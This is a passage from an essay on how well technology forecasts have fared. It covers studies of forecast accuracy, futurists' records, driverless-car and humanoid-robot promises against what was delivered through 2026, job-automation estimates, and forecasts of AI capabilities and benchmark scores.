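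The studies disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop in accuracy after ten years, but Mullins found almost none, with accuracy of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The 30% rule may hide part of the decline, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. In both studies, forecast dates were about as likely to be too late as too early, so there is no general rule that technology takes longer than people expect.

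Mullins found that forecasts from quantitative trends were right 48% of the time, those from scenarios and games 30%, and those from expert opinion 16%. Almost all of the expert forecasts in that sample come from one 1964 RAND report, so the low score may reflect that report more than experts in general. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. This distinction is useful for judging scenarios because they depend mostly on their authors' judgement once they go beyond the trends.

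Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference, with accuracy of 87% for technologies that collect, process or disrupt information and 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. AI scenarios begin with software and end with factories, so their later parts cover technologies that have been harder to forecast. Robots may be an exception. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technology were both more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why.

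Forecasting a technology's effects on society seems even harder. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. In Mullins's sample, economic forecasts were right only 18% of the time, the lowest rate of any field.

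These percentages are all rough. Mullins reported that every method did better than a random guesser, who would be right 21% of the time, but her results don't support that for experts' opinions, which scored below the guesser. Her test could show only that they weren't clearly worse. In the notes to his essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser adds that her team treated nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. For example, forecasters in 1978 expected 55.2% of working-age Canadian women to be employed in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. Most people would call that a near miss, but the team marked it as wrong because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

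### Two readings of the futurists' record

Two careful readers have drawn nearly opposite conclusions about futurists from the same sort of evidence. Holden Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to a common objection to his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history. The objection is that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong, so they aren't worth listening to. He asked the research firm Arb to grade the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They were famous for their stories, so he wasn't choosing people because their predictions had come true.

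Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and also rated how much each prediction differed from what people believed at the time. The results below are for predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
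| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky rates Asimov's predictions as impressive, Clarke's as solid and Heinlein's as poor. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Since these writers were guessing casually, Karnofsky thinks that people who spend thousands of hours on a forecast and give probabilities should do better.

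Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of their predictions were too vague to grade. Among the futurists who had made enough clear predictions, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. According to Luu, most of the futurists knew their subjects only superficially, applied one or two big ideas to everything, and didn't examine their mistakes. For comparison, Luu added some people with better records, including the programmer Steve Yegge (50%) and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who understood their industry in detail.

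The way ambiguous predictions were scored can't explain the gap. If all of them counted as wrong, Asimov would still score 35%, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 28%. The choice of people probably matters more, because professional futurists have a reason to make startling predictions, which are usually false.

Accuracy rates also depend on how strictly predictions are graded. Kurzweil is the only person whom both Karnofsky and Luu discuss. Karnofsky cites outside gradings of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Both results are much better than the 7% accuracy Luu found, though Luu graded a different list of predictions.

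Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky wants to know whether a thoughtful person's surprising predictions have a reasonable chance of coming true, because even a modest chance of something as important as transformative AI would deserve attention. A 40% hit rate is encouraging by that standard but discouraging for Luu, who asks whether readers should rely on a forecaster's methods.

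Karnofsky's evidence is weaker than it first appears when applied to scenarios with specific dates. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 predictions were difficult, purely about technology, clearly dated and clearly right or wrong, and 11 of those were right. That is a respectable score, but 18 predictions are too few to show whether futurists can predict when something will happen.

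Luu's evidence is limited too, because the accurate forecasters came from Luu's own memory, which Luu acknowledges could bias the comparison. Wise's older study found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject, so it doesn't support the idea that insiders forecast better. If a scenario's writers have worked at AI companies, that is a good reason to read their account of how AI research works, but a weaker reason to trust their dates.

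### How accuracy fades, and for whom

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing the questions himself. Starting in the 1980s, he asked experts to give probabilities for the possible answers to questions such as whether a governing party would lose its majority or whether a country's growth would speed up. Each question had a fixed set of answers, so the score for random guessing was known. In a later book, Tetlock wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people often quote this as proof that nobody can forecast further ahead than that.

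The decline was smaller than the quotation suggests. Muehlhauser's notes for Open Philanthropy give the scores from Tetlock's 2005 book, which the table converts into more familiar units. Short-term forecasts were for one or two years ahead, and long-term ones were usually for three to five.

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
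|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 percentage points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

Experts' forecasts were slightly less accurate at longer range and lost their small advantage over non-experts' forecasts. Neither group's accuracy had much room to fall, because even the one- and two-year forecasts explained only about a sixth of what happened.

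Individuals differ more than these averages show. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% about as often as expected by chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead. Their accuracy might therefore decline slowly over longer periods too, but this is a guess, because most of the project's questions covered one to six months.

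Some of Tetlock's original forecasts ran for 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Tetlock and colleagues, analyzes these forecasts, which covered things that seldom change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders run. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage at shorter range. A plausible explanation is that building a bomb takes many years of preparation that specialists can follow, while borders often move because of a sudden crisis.

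### Why trends are easier to predict than events

Something similar probably explains Albright's results for computers. He points out that by 1967 computing and communication had been getting better and cheaper for years, and that this made accurate long-range forecasts possible. Such a trend combines the work of many companies and laboratories, so if one fails, another often makes up for it. A single event, such as a treaty or a theft, may depend on a handful of people whose decisions don't average out.

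Trends also end, and it is easier to see afterwards which ones were going to last. Kay (1998) argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that extending the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated change in transport, new materials and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Luu similarly complains that the futurist Alvin Toffler often declared a trend important just as it was about to stop.

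Forecasters can calculate how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be if the trend continues. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Taking logarithms turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line.

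Suppose a forecaster has data on m yearly changes and wants to predict the cost τ years ahead. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the past changes. The forecast can go wrong in two ways.

- *New shocks.* Each future year adds a shock with variance K², where K is the typical size of a shock. If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to K²τ.
- *The wrong slope.* Past shocks distort the estimate of the drift, which therefore has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in every future year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, or K²τ²/m.

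The total variance is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The typical error is the square root of this. With six years of data, the expression in brackets is 1 + 1/6 ≈ 1.17 for a one-year forecast and 5 + 25/6 ≈ 9.17 for a five-year forecast. The ratio is 7.9, so a five-year forecast typically misses by about √7.9 ≈ 2.8 times as much as a one-year forecast. The next table extends the calculation.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 6 years of data | Typical error with 30 years of data |
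|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 5.7 |

(Errors in each column are multiples of that column's one-year error.) If K is 10%, a forecaster with six years of data will typically be wrong by about 11% after one year and by a factor of about 1.35 after five. When forecasters look further ahead than their data go back (τ > m), the error in the slope adds more to the forecast error than all the new shocks combined, so their accuracy depends mainly on having the slope right.

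Farmer and Lafond tested their method by "hindcasting", which means forecasting from only the data available at some past date and comparing the result with what followed. The full version of their method also allows shocks in neighbouring years to be related. Forecast errors for very different technologies followed the same pattern, so a forecaster can say in advance how far off a trend forecast is likely to be, which few past scenario writers and futurists could have done.

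Knowing how much of a technology will be produced adds little to a forecast of its cost. Under Wright's law, costs fall with the total amount produced so far, not simply with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches and finds that Wright's law predicts only slightly better and that both usually err in the same direction. The two rules give much the same answer when production grows steadily. They would differ if production suddenly jumped, as robot production does in *AI 2027*, but there are few past examples of how such a jump affects costs.

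### When a scenario leaves the trend

METR's time-horizon data go back only to 2019, so they resemble the six-year case. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and nobody knows whether their formula fits measures of AI ability. If it does, and if a typical yearly shock is half a doubling (an invented figure), a five-year forecast would usually be wrong by about one and a half doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is an error of about eleven months, which is small for a forecast of this kind.

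The error from choosing the wrong doubling time is much larger. Over five years, AI's time horizon would double about 9 times at the pace since 2019 and about 17 times at the recent pace of 3.6 months. The difference is eight doublings, more than five times the error from the formula. The formula misses this because it allows for errors in measuring the drift but assumes that the drift itself stays the same.

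In a scenario where AI speeds up its own development, the slope of the trend changes, and the formula can't give a probability for that change. Under the formula, the sudden acceleration in the 2027 chapters of *AI 2027* would count as a run of extremely unlikely shocks, but only because the formula leaves out the proposed cause. The good record of trend forecasting in computing supports at most the earlier chapters, which extend existing trends.

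If such long-lasting accelerations had been common among the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts would have been badly wrong, and they weren't. Decades ago, Kurzweil also predicted that better technology would speed up the improvement of technology, so that computers would progress faster than exponentially. Luu reports that growth fell short of Kurzweil's expectations even in many areas that grew quickly, and that engineers were already warning of physical limits when Kurzweil made his predictions.

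Forecasters who expect a takeoff can fairly reply that those computers helped engineers but never replaced them, so the loop was never complete. They can also point to the faster progress that came with reasoning models in 2024, which a straight-line extrapolation from 2023 would have missed.

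## How forecasts of robots, driverless cars and job automation have done

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for the robot forecasts in scenarios such as *AI 2027*. Companies with large budgets promised that software would take over driving, a common physical job, and nearly all the dates they gave have passed.

### What the companies promised

In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. Ford planned to use it in taxi services first and sell it to consumers later (Durbin, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016). The company was aiming for level 4 on the automation scale drawn up by SAE, an engineering society (GovTech, *Ford*). A level 4 car does all the driving itself, though perhaps only in a certain area or in good weather, while a level 5 car can do so anywhere. Ford backed the plan by putting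 $75 million into a sensor maker (Korosec, *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*, 2016).

Its competitors made similar promises.

| Company and year | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced driverless taxis by 2021 | No service. Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Tesla, 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
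| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and General Motors disbanded it in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis in the first two years of production | About 1,500 by May 2025 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020. A small service began in 2025, with a supervisor in each car |

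*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), a yearly review by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, includes twenty predictions that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those had come true, even late.

That count depends on a strict meaning of "driverless". In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, let the public in part of the Phoenix area hail cars with nobody in the driver's seat. A 2015 prediction that such a service would exist somewhere by 2020 would have been right. The predictions that failed badly were about the number of cars and how many places they would serve.

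Executives also have an incentive to sound confident, because an ambitious date can attract investors and engineers. Their record is therefore a better guide to the reliability of company announcements than of forecasts by people without that incentive.

### Where the service stood in late 2026

In October 2026 Waymo operated in 15 American metropolitan areas and was preparing to enter about a dozen more cities, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). The count is uncertain, however. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) listed 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) listed 14 cities a day later. A city can also have more than one starting date, because Waymo admits riders gradually. Service began in San Diego and Tampa in September but opened to everyone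 only on 14 October (Waymo, 2026).

The fleet has grown quickly from a very small base. The May 2025 figure comes from Brooks, and the February 2026 figure comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The October figure and the 2027 target come from DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026), and the target for the end of 2026 comes from Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026).

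| Date | Waymo vehicles |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,500 |
| February 2026 | 3,000 |
| October 2026 | 4,000 |
| End of 2026 | 8,000 (planned) |
| End of 2027 | 20,000 (planned) |

Waymo's fleet doubled about once a year between May 2025 and October 2026. It would have to double every six months to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the number Waymo had hoped to have in the early 2020s. Today's fleet makes up about one in 65,000 of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States.

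Some limits on this growth would remain even with better software. Waymo expects to have imported 5,100 vehicles from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr by the end of 2026. Herger notes that these face a 127.5% tariff and that the American government has banned imports of Chinese cars with connected or autonomous software. But a Zeekr with Waymo's sensors costs an estimated $98,000 to $115,000, compared with about $200,000 for one of the old Jaguars.

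Demand may be another limit. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, while miles driven rose 18%. Nearly half of those miles had no passenger. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months after safety incidents, which explains part of the drop in rides, but it may also have added cars faster than customers.

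Tesla now runs cars without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. By October 2026 these cars had driven 3.3 million miles in total, about as far as Waymo's cars in California drive in nine days.

### What counts as driverless

Brooks recalls that when he wrote his first predictions in 2018, "self-driving" meant a car that could go wherever its owner told it to without human help. It now usually means a taxi service in certain areas, with remote staff who help when a car gets stuck. Brooks argues that this is a lesser achievement.

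Waymo describes the remote help its cars receive as advice. When a car is unsure, it sends a question to a human agent and can reject the answer. The company also told Congress in a letter that its staff had never moved a car remotely in normal service on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The safety researcher Phil Koopman rejects the distinction between advising and driving in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), arguing that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether car and helper are safe together. Some evidence for his view comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

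All seven companies that the senator's office questioned refused to say how often their staff step in. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed it happened every few miles. Figures from California's regulator, which Hubbard analysed, now suggest it is much rarer. Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or once every 206 miles. The true rate of contact could be higher if cars also send questions to staff without stopping, but the rate Brooks reported looks far too high unless such questions are very common.

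Rare requests for human help can still cause trouble if they all come at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and often asked staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

Whether a forecast of driverless cars came true depends on which of these meanings the forecaster had in mind.

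| Meaning | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A public taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat, in a limited area, with remote help | Since 2020 |
| The same without any remote help | Not yet |
| Such a service in most large American cities | Not yet |
| A private car that can drive itself anywhere | Not yet |

For a forecast of job automation, the amount of paid human work is a more useful measure than any of these definitions. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. Waymo also needs people to clean and charge the cars, and it pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Even so, it has removed most of the driver's labour, although it has not built the car that engineers promised in 2016.

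### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dozens of predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight. He dated each one "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He grades them every New Year's Day and has promised to continue until 2050.

| Prediction in 2018 | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars make up 30% of American car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
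| AI's "next big thing" after deep learning emerges | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts the language models of 2023 |
| Conversational agents with long-term memory are in use | 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
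| Driverless taxis serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | No earlier than 2028 | 15 metropolitan areas |
| Robots carry packages from a van into a house | No earlier than 2028 | No convincing demonstration by mid-2026 |

Many people in 2018 thought these dates were far too pessimistic, and Brooks deserves credit for going against that view. Overall, he thinks he was slightly too optimistic. He also admits that he did not foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which he puts at 38% a year for eight years.

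His record is weaker than his own grades suggest, partly because of the format. A "no earlier than 2028" prediction is correct if the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Only one of his 18 predictions about cars includes a year by which something should happen, so the set can show that he was too pessimistic, but almost never that he was too optimistic. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

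Brooks also grades himself, and several of his decisions are open to dispute. He counts language models as an example of what came after deep learning, which is doubtful because, as he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard, they are a form of deep learning. He is also inconsistent about driverless taxis. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he expected no earlier than 2032, but he doesn't count it because humans help the cars. Yet in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he decided that services with remote help would count towards the 50 cities. If he applied that rule to both predictions, the 2032 prediction would be wrong by about eight years.

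In the same post, Brooks graded seven predictions before their dates had arrived, including the one about 50 cities. He reasoned that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and couldn't then expand fivefold in a single year. But Waymo passed ten within weeks, and from 15 it would need to grow only a little more than threefold. He will probably still be right, since a dozen more cities would bring the total to 27. The result may depend on how a grader counts cities, however, because Waymo's Phoenix service also reaches Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, which are themselves among the hundred biggest.

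Some of his later judgements became outdated sooner. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States and that Tesla was not on the way to a real service. Within the year Tesla was carrying passengers without supervisors. Its service is still small, so he could yet be right about the business.

### Robot hands and the four time scales

Brooks's main prediction about robots is that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoid robots to remain too dangerous for people to stand near unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanism.

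His argument is about touch and force, which people use to pick up things they can't see, move several small objects around in one hand, and steady a load against a hip. He thinks most companies train robots with methods that ignore or cancel out these forces, so more data of the same kind won't help. A robot heavy enough to carry large loads or support an elderly person getting out of bed can also injure someone if it falls.

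Brooks has built and sold such machines for decades, so his scepticism draws on experience. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots. The word "pathetic" will be hard to grade, especially since he accepts that robot hands may improve markedly by 2036. A list of ten household tasks with time limits would have made a better forecast.

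In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks explained why he generally expects slow change. He thinks people see one stage of a technology's development or deployment move quickly and wrongly assume the others will too.

| Stage | How long it takes, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| From a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer |
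| Hype | Can build up within months |
| From a finished product to mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| From mass use to a changed economy | More than 50 years |

Driverless cars took decades to get from early demonstrations to a public service. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a German motorway, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. Waymo's public service opened in 2020 and reached 4,000 cars in 2026. *AI 2027*, by contrast, describes robots spreading through special economic zones within about a year of superintelligence arriving.

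The estimates come from examples he picked, and other examples would give shorter times. His example of software spreading slowly is Linux, a free operating system that took about two decades to win over Microsoft, but Linux had to displace products that already worked. Chatbots had no such rival and reached huge numbers of people within months. More importantly, people did all the engineering in his examples. If AI could do most of it, the first and third stages might be much shorter, though the physical tests and factory construction would remain. His time scales are a sensible starting point for robots that human engineers develop, but a much weaker guide to what would follow superintelligence.

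### Humanoid robots, promised and delivered

Humanoid robots are now at the stage driverless cars were at in 2016, with large investments, impressive videos and forecast dates that are close. Elon Musk told Tesla's staff in March 2025 that the company would build at least 5,000 of its Optimus robots that year. In April 2026 Tesla was still installing the production lines.

Chinese companies have delivered far more. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, most of them from Chinese companies. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2024 that shipments would reach about 250,000 in 2030. The head of a humanoid company, whom Brooks cites, expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots.

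| Forecast for 2030 | Multiple of 2025 shipments | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs: 250,000 shipped in the year | 19 | 81% a year |
| Company head: 13 million in American homes | About 1,000 | Shipments double roughly every six months |

The second row is approximate because it compares robots in use with one year's shipments. Growth of 81% a year is more than twice Falcon 9's rate, but young products have grown that fast from a small base, so the bank's forecast is ambitious but not absurd. The other forecast would require a machine that can do useful housework, and nobody sells one. Brooks says companies' plans for home robots all involve a person controlling them remotely. He also quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which several humanoid makers said their industry was overhyped.

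Shipments are also a poor measure of how much work robots do. Many early humanoids go to laboratories, exhibitions and companies that want to experiment with them. Forecasting automation requires knowing how many hours robots work in place of people, and manufacturers rarely publish that figure.

Industrial robots provide a steadier base rate. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, companies installed 526,000 robots in 2021, 553,000 in 2022, 541,000 in 2023 and 542,000 in 2024. Annual installations had more than doubled in a decade but then stayed flat for three years, even as AI improved rapidly. In 2025 the federation forecast that installations would pass 700,000 in 2028, while *AI 2027* has a million new robots a month by the end of 2028.

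These numbers are mostly for robot arms that repeat a fixed movement, which companies buy when they build car and electronics factories. A robot that could learn new tasks might sell to many more customers. The flat trend is therefore good evidence about the late 2020s if robots stay similar, but it can't rule out a jump after a breakthrough.

### Signs of faster progress

The strongest evidence for such a breakthrough came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. Brooks had said in January that humanoids had not yet demonstrated this kind of practical factory work.

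A factory needs a success rate above 96%. If failures are independent, a robot with a 96% success rate has only a 13% chance of handling 50 parts in a row without a mistake. A person would have to step in about 20 times in every 500 parts. That might be acceptable if mistakes were cheap and one worker could watch many robots, as Waymo's agents each cover about 43 cars, but not if each mistake stopped the line.

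Also in November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpense language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which is low for a machine but surprisingly high for a model that doesn't specialize in robotics. The result suggests that some of the progress in language models carries over to robots, so robots might improve faster than they have in the past. But simulations simplify contact and friction, the problems Brooks considers hardest.

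Driverless cars took eight years to get from Brooks's ride to Waymo's public service. If humanoid robots took as long, a demonstration in 2026 would lead to a first real service in 2034. They could reach factories sooner, because factories are more orderly than streets and their owners can keep people away from the machines. They would probably take longer to reach homes.

### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

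The best-known forecast of job automation comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They put 47% of American employment at high risk of computerisation. Newspapers and politicians often misread this as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within 20 years.

Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations that they and other machine-learning researchers felt confident about. They labelled each one automatable or not, judging whether computers could do all its tasks if enough data were available. They trained a program to predict the labels from nine features of each job, such as how much it required manual dexterity, originality or persuasion. The program estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Those with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

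The probability is the program's estimate that an occupation belongs with those the researchers had labelled automatable. It isn't the share of jobs that will disappear, and it isn't tied to a date. The researchers "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that also depends on wages, regulation and politics. But they were partly to blame for the misreading, because they wrote that the occupations might be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two". On that timeline, 2033 is the latest fair date for judging even the claim that automating these occupations is technically possible.

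Later researchers got very different numbers from similar judgements. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. They used workers' own descriptions of their work, and found that people with the same job title often do different tasks, including some that are hard to automate. A bookkeeper who spends half the week talking to clients is harder to replace than one who only keeps accounts. Neither figure measures how many jobs companies have automated, so the gap mainly shows how much the result depends on the method.

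The 47% figure has done badly so far as a forecast of job losses, though Frey and Osborne never presented it as one. American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013. Frey and Osborne's program gave accountants' jobs a 94% probability of being automatable and heavy lorry drivers' jobs 79%, and the United States had more people in both occupations in 2024 than in 2013. But total employment is a crude test, because people who lose one job can find another, and a growing economy can hide the loss of particular tasks.

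The program's ranking of jobs may be the more revealing mistake. It put the probability of automation at 89% for taxi drivers and only 4% for application software developers, because it treated original thinking as a barrier. Thirteen years later, AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, while driverless taxis operate in a small part of the country.

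## How forecasts of AI capabilities have done

For decades, people who predicted human-level machines expected them too early. More recently, forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on particular tests. These errors are compatible because a test measures a much narrower range of abilities than a machine would need to do everyone's job.

### Always twenty years away

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but no machine had come close by 1985.

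In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to attract interest but far enough away that the predictor won't soon be proved wrong. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and to predictions whose dates had passed without human-level AI arriving.

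This is a good reason to give little weight to a date that a confident expert gives without supporting reasons. It isn't evidence that human-level AI is still twenty years away, since people may well have made the same guesses however far away it really was.

Surveys collect probabilities from many researchers, but their results haven't been stable either. Katja Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of AI researchers gave 2061 as the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their 2022 survey gave 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 survey moved this date to 2047, and moved the date for a 50% chance of automating all occupations from 2164 to 2116.

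The survey's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years in a single year. ChatGPT, released between the last two rounds, surprised the public, but OpenAI had built it largely from methods it had already published, so researchers who followed the field had less reason to change their minds. The jump suggests that many respondents hadn't thought hard about their earlier answers.

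### Scores that rose faster than expected

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check because the results arrive within a year or two. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects. They expected the best MATH score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts had expected even less progress than the forecasters did.

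A larger test began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to four AI results that later occurred. The QuALITY benchmark tests understanding of long passages.

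| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% each time would score 0.25. But language models improved quickly at all of these things together, so the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

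The same people who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On these questions, experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

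Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

Past trends can also be misleading. The best language models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, but in December of that year OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%.

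The tournament's organisers wanted to learn whether accurate short-term forecasters hold particular views about the distant future. Such a link would let readers use the resolved questions to decide whose warnings to believe, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. That is weak evidence against a link, because 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, are a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI. Still, neither people who expect a fast takeoff nor sceptics can use the tournament to argue, as both often do, that the best forecasters agree with them.

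### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

Most of the forecasters in the tournament had not specialised in AI. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked a very different group of 421 people to predict the following year, recruiting them mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

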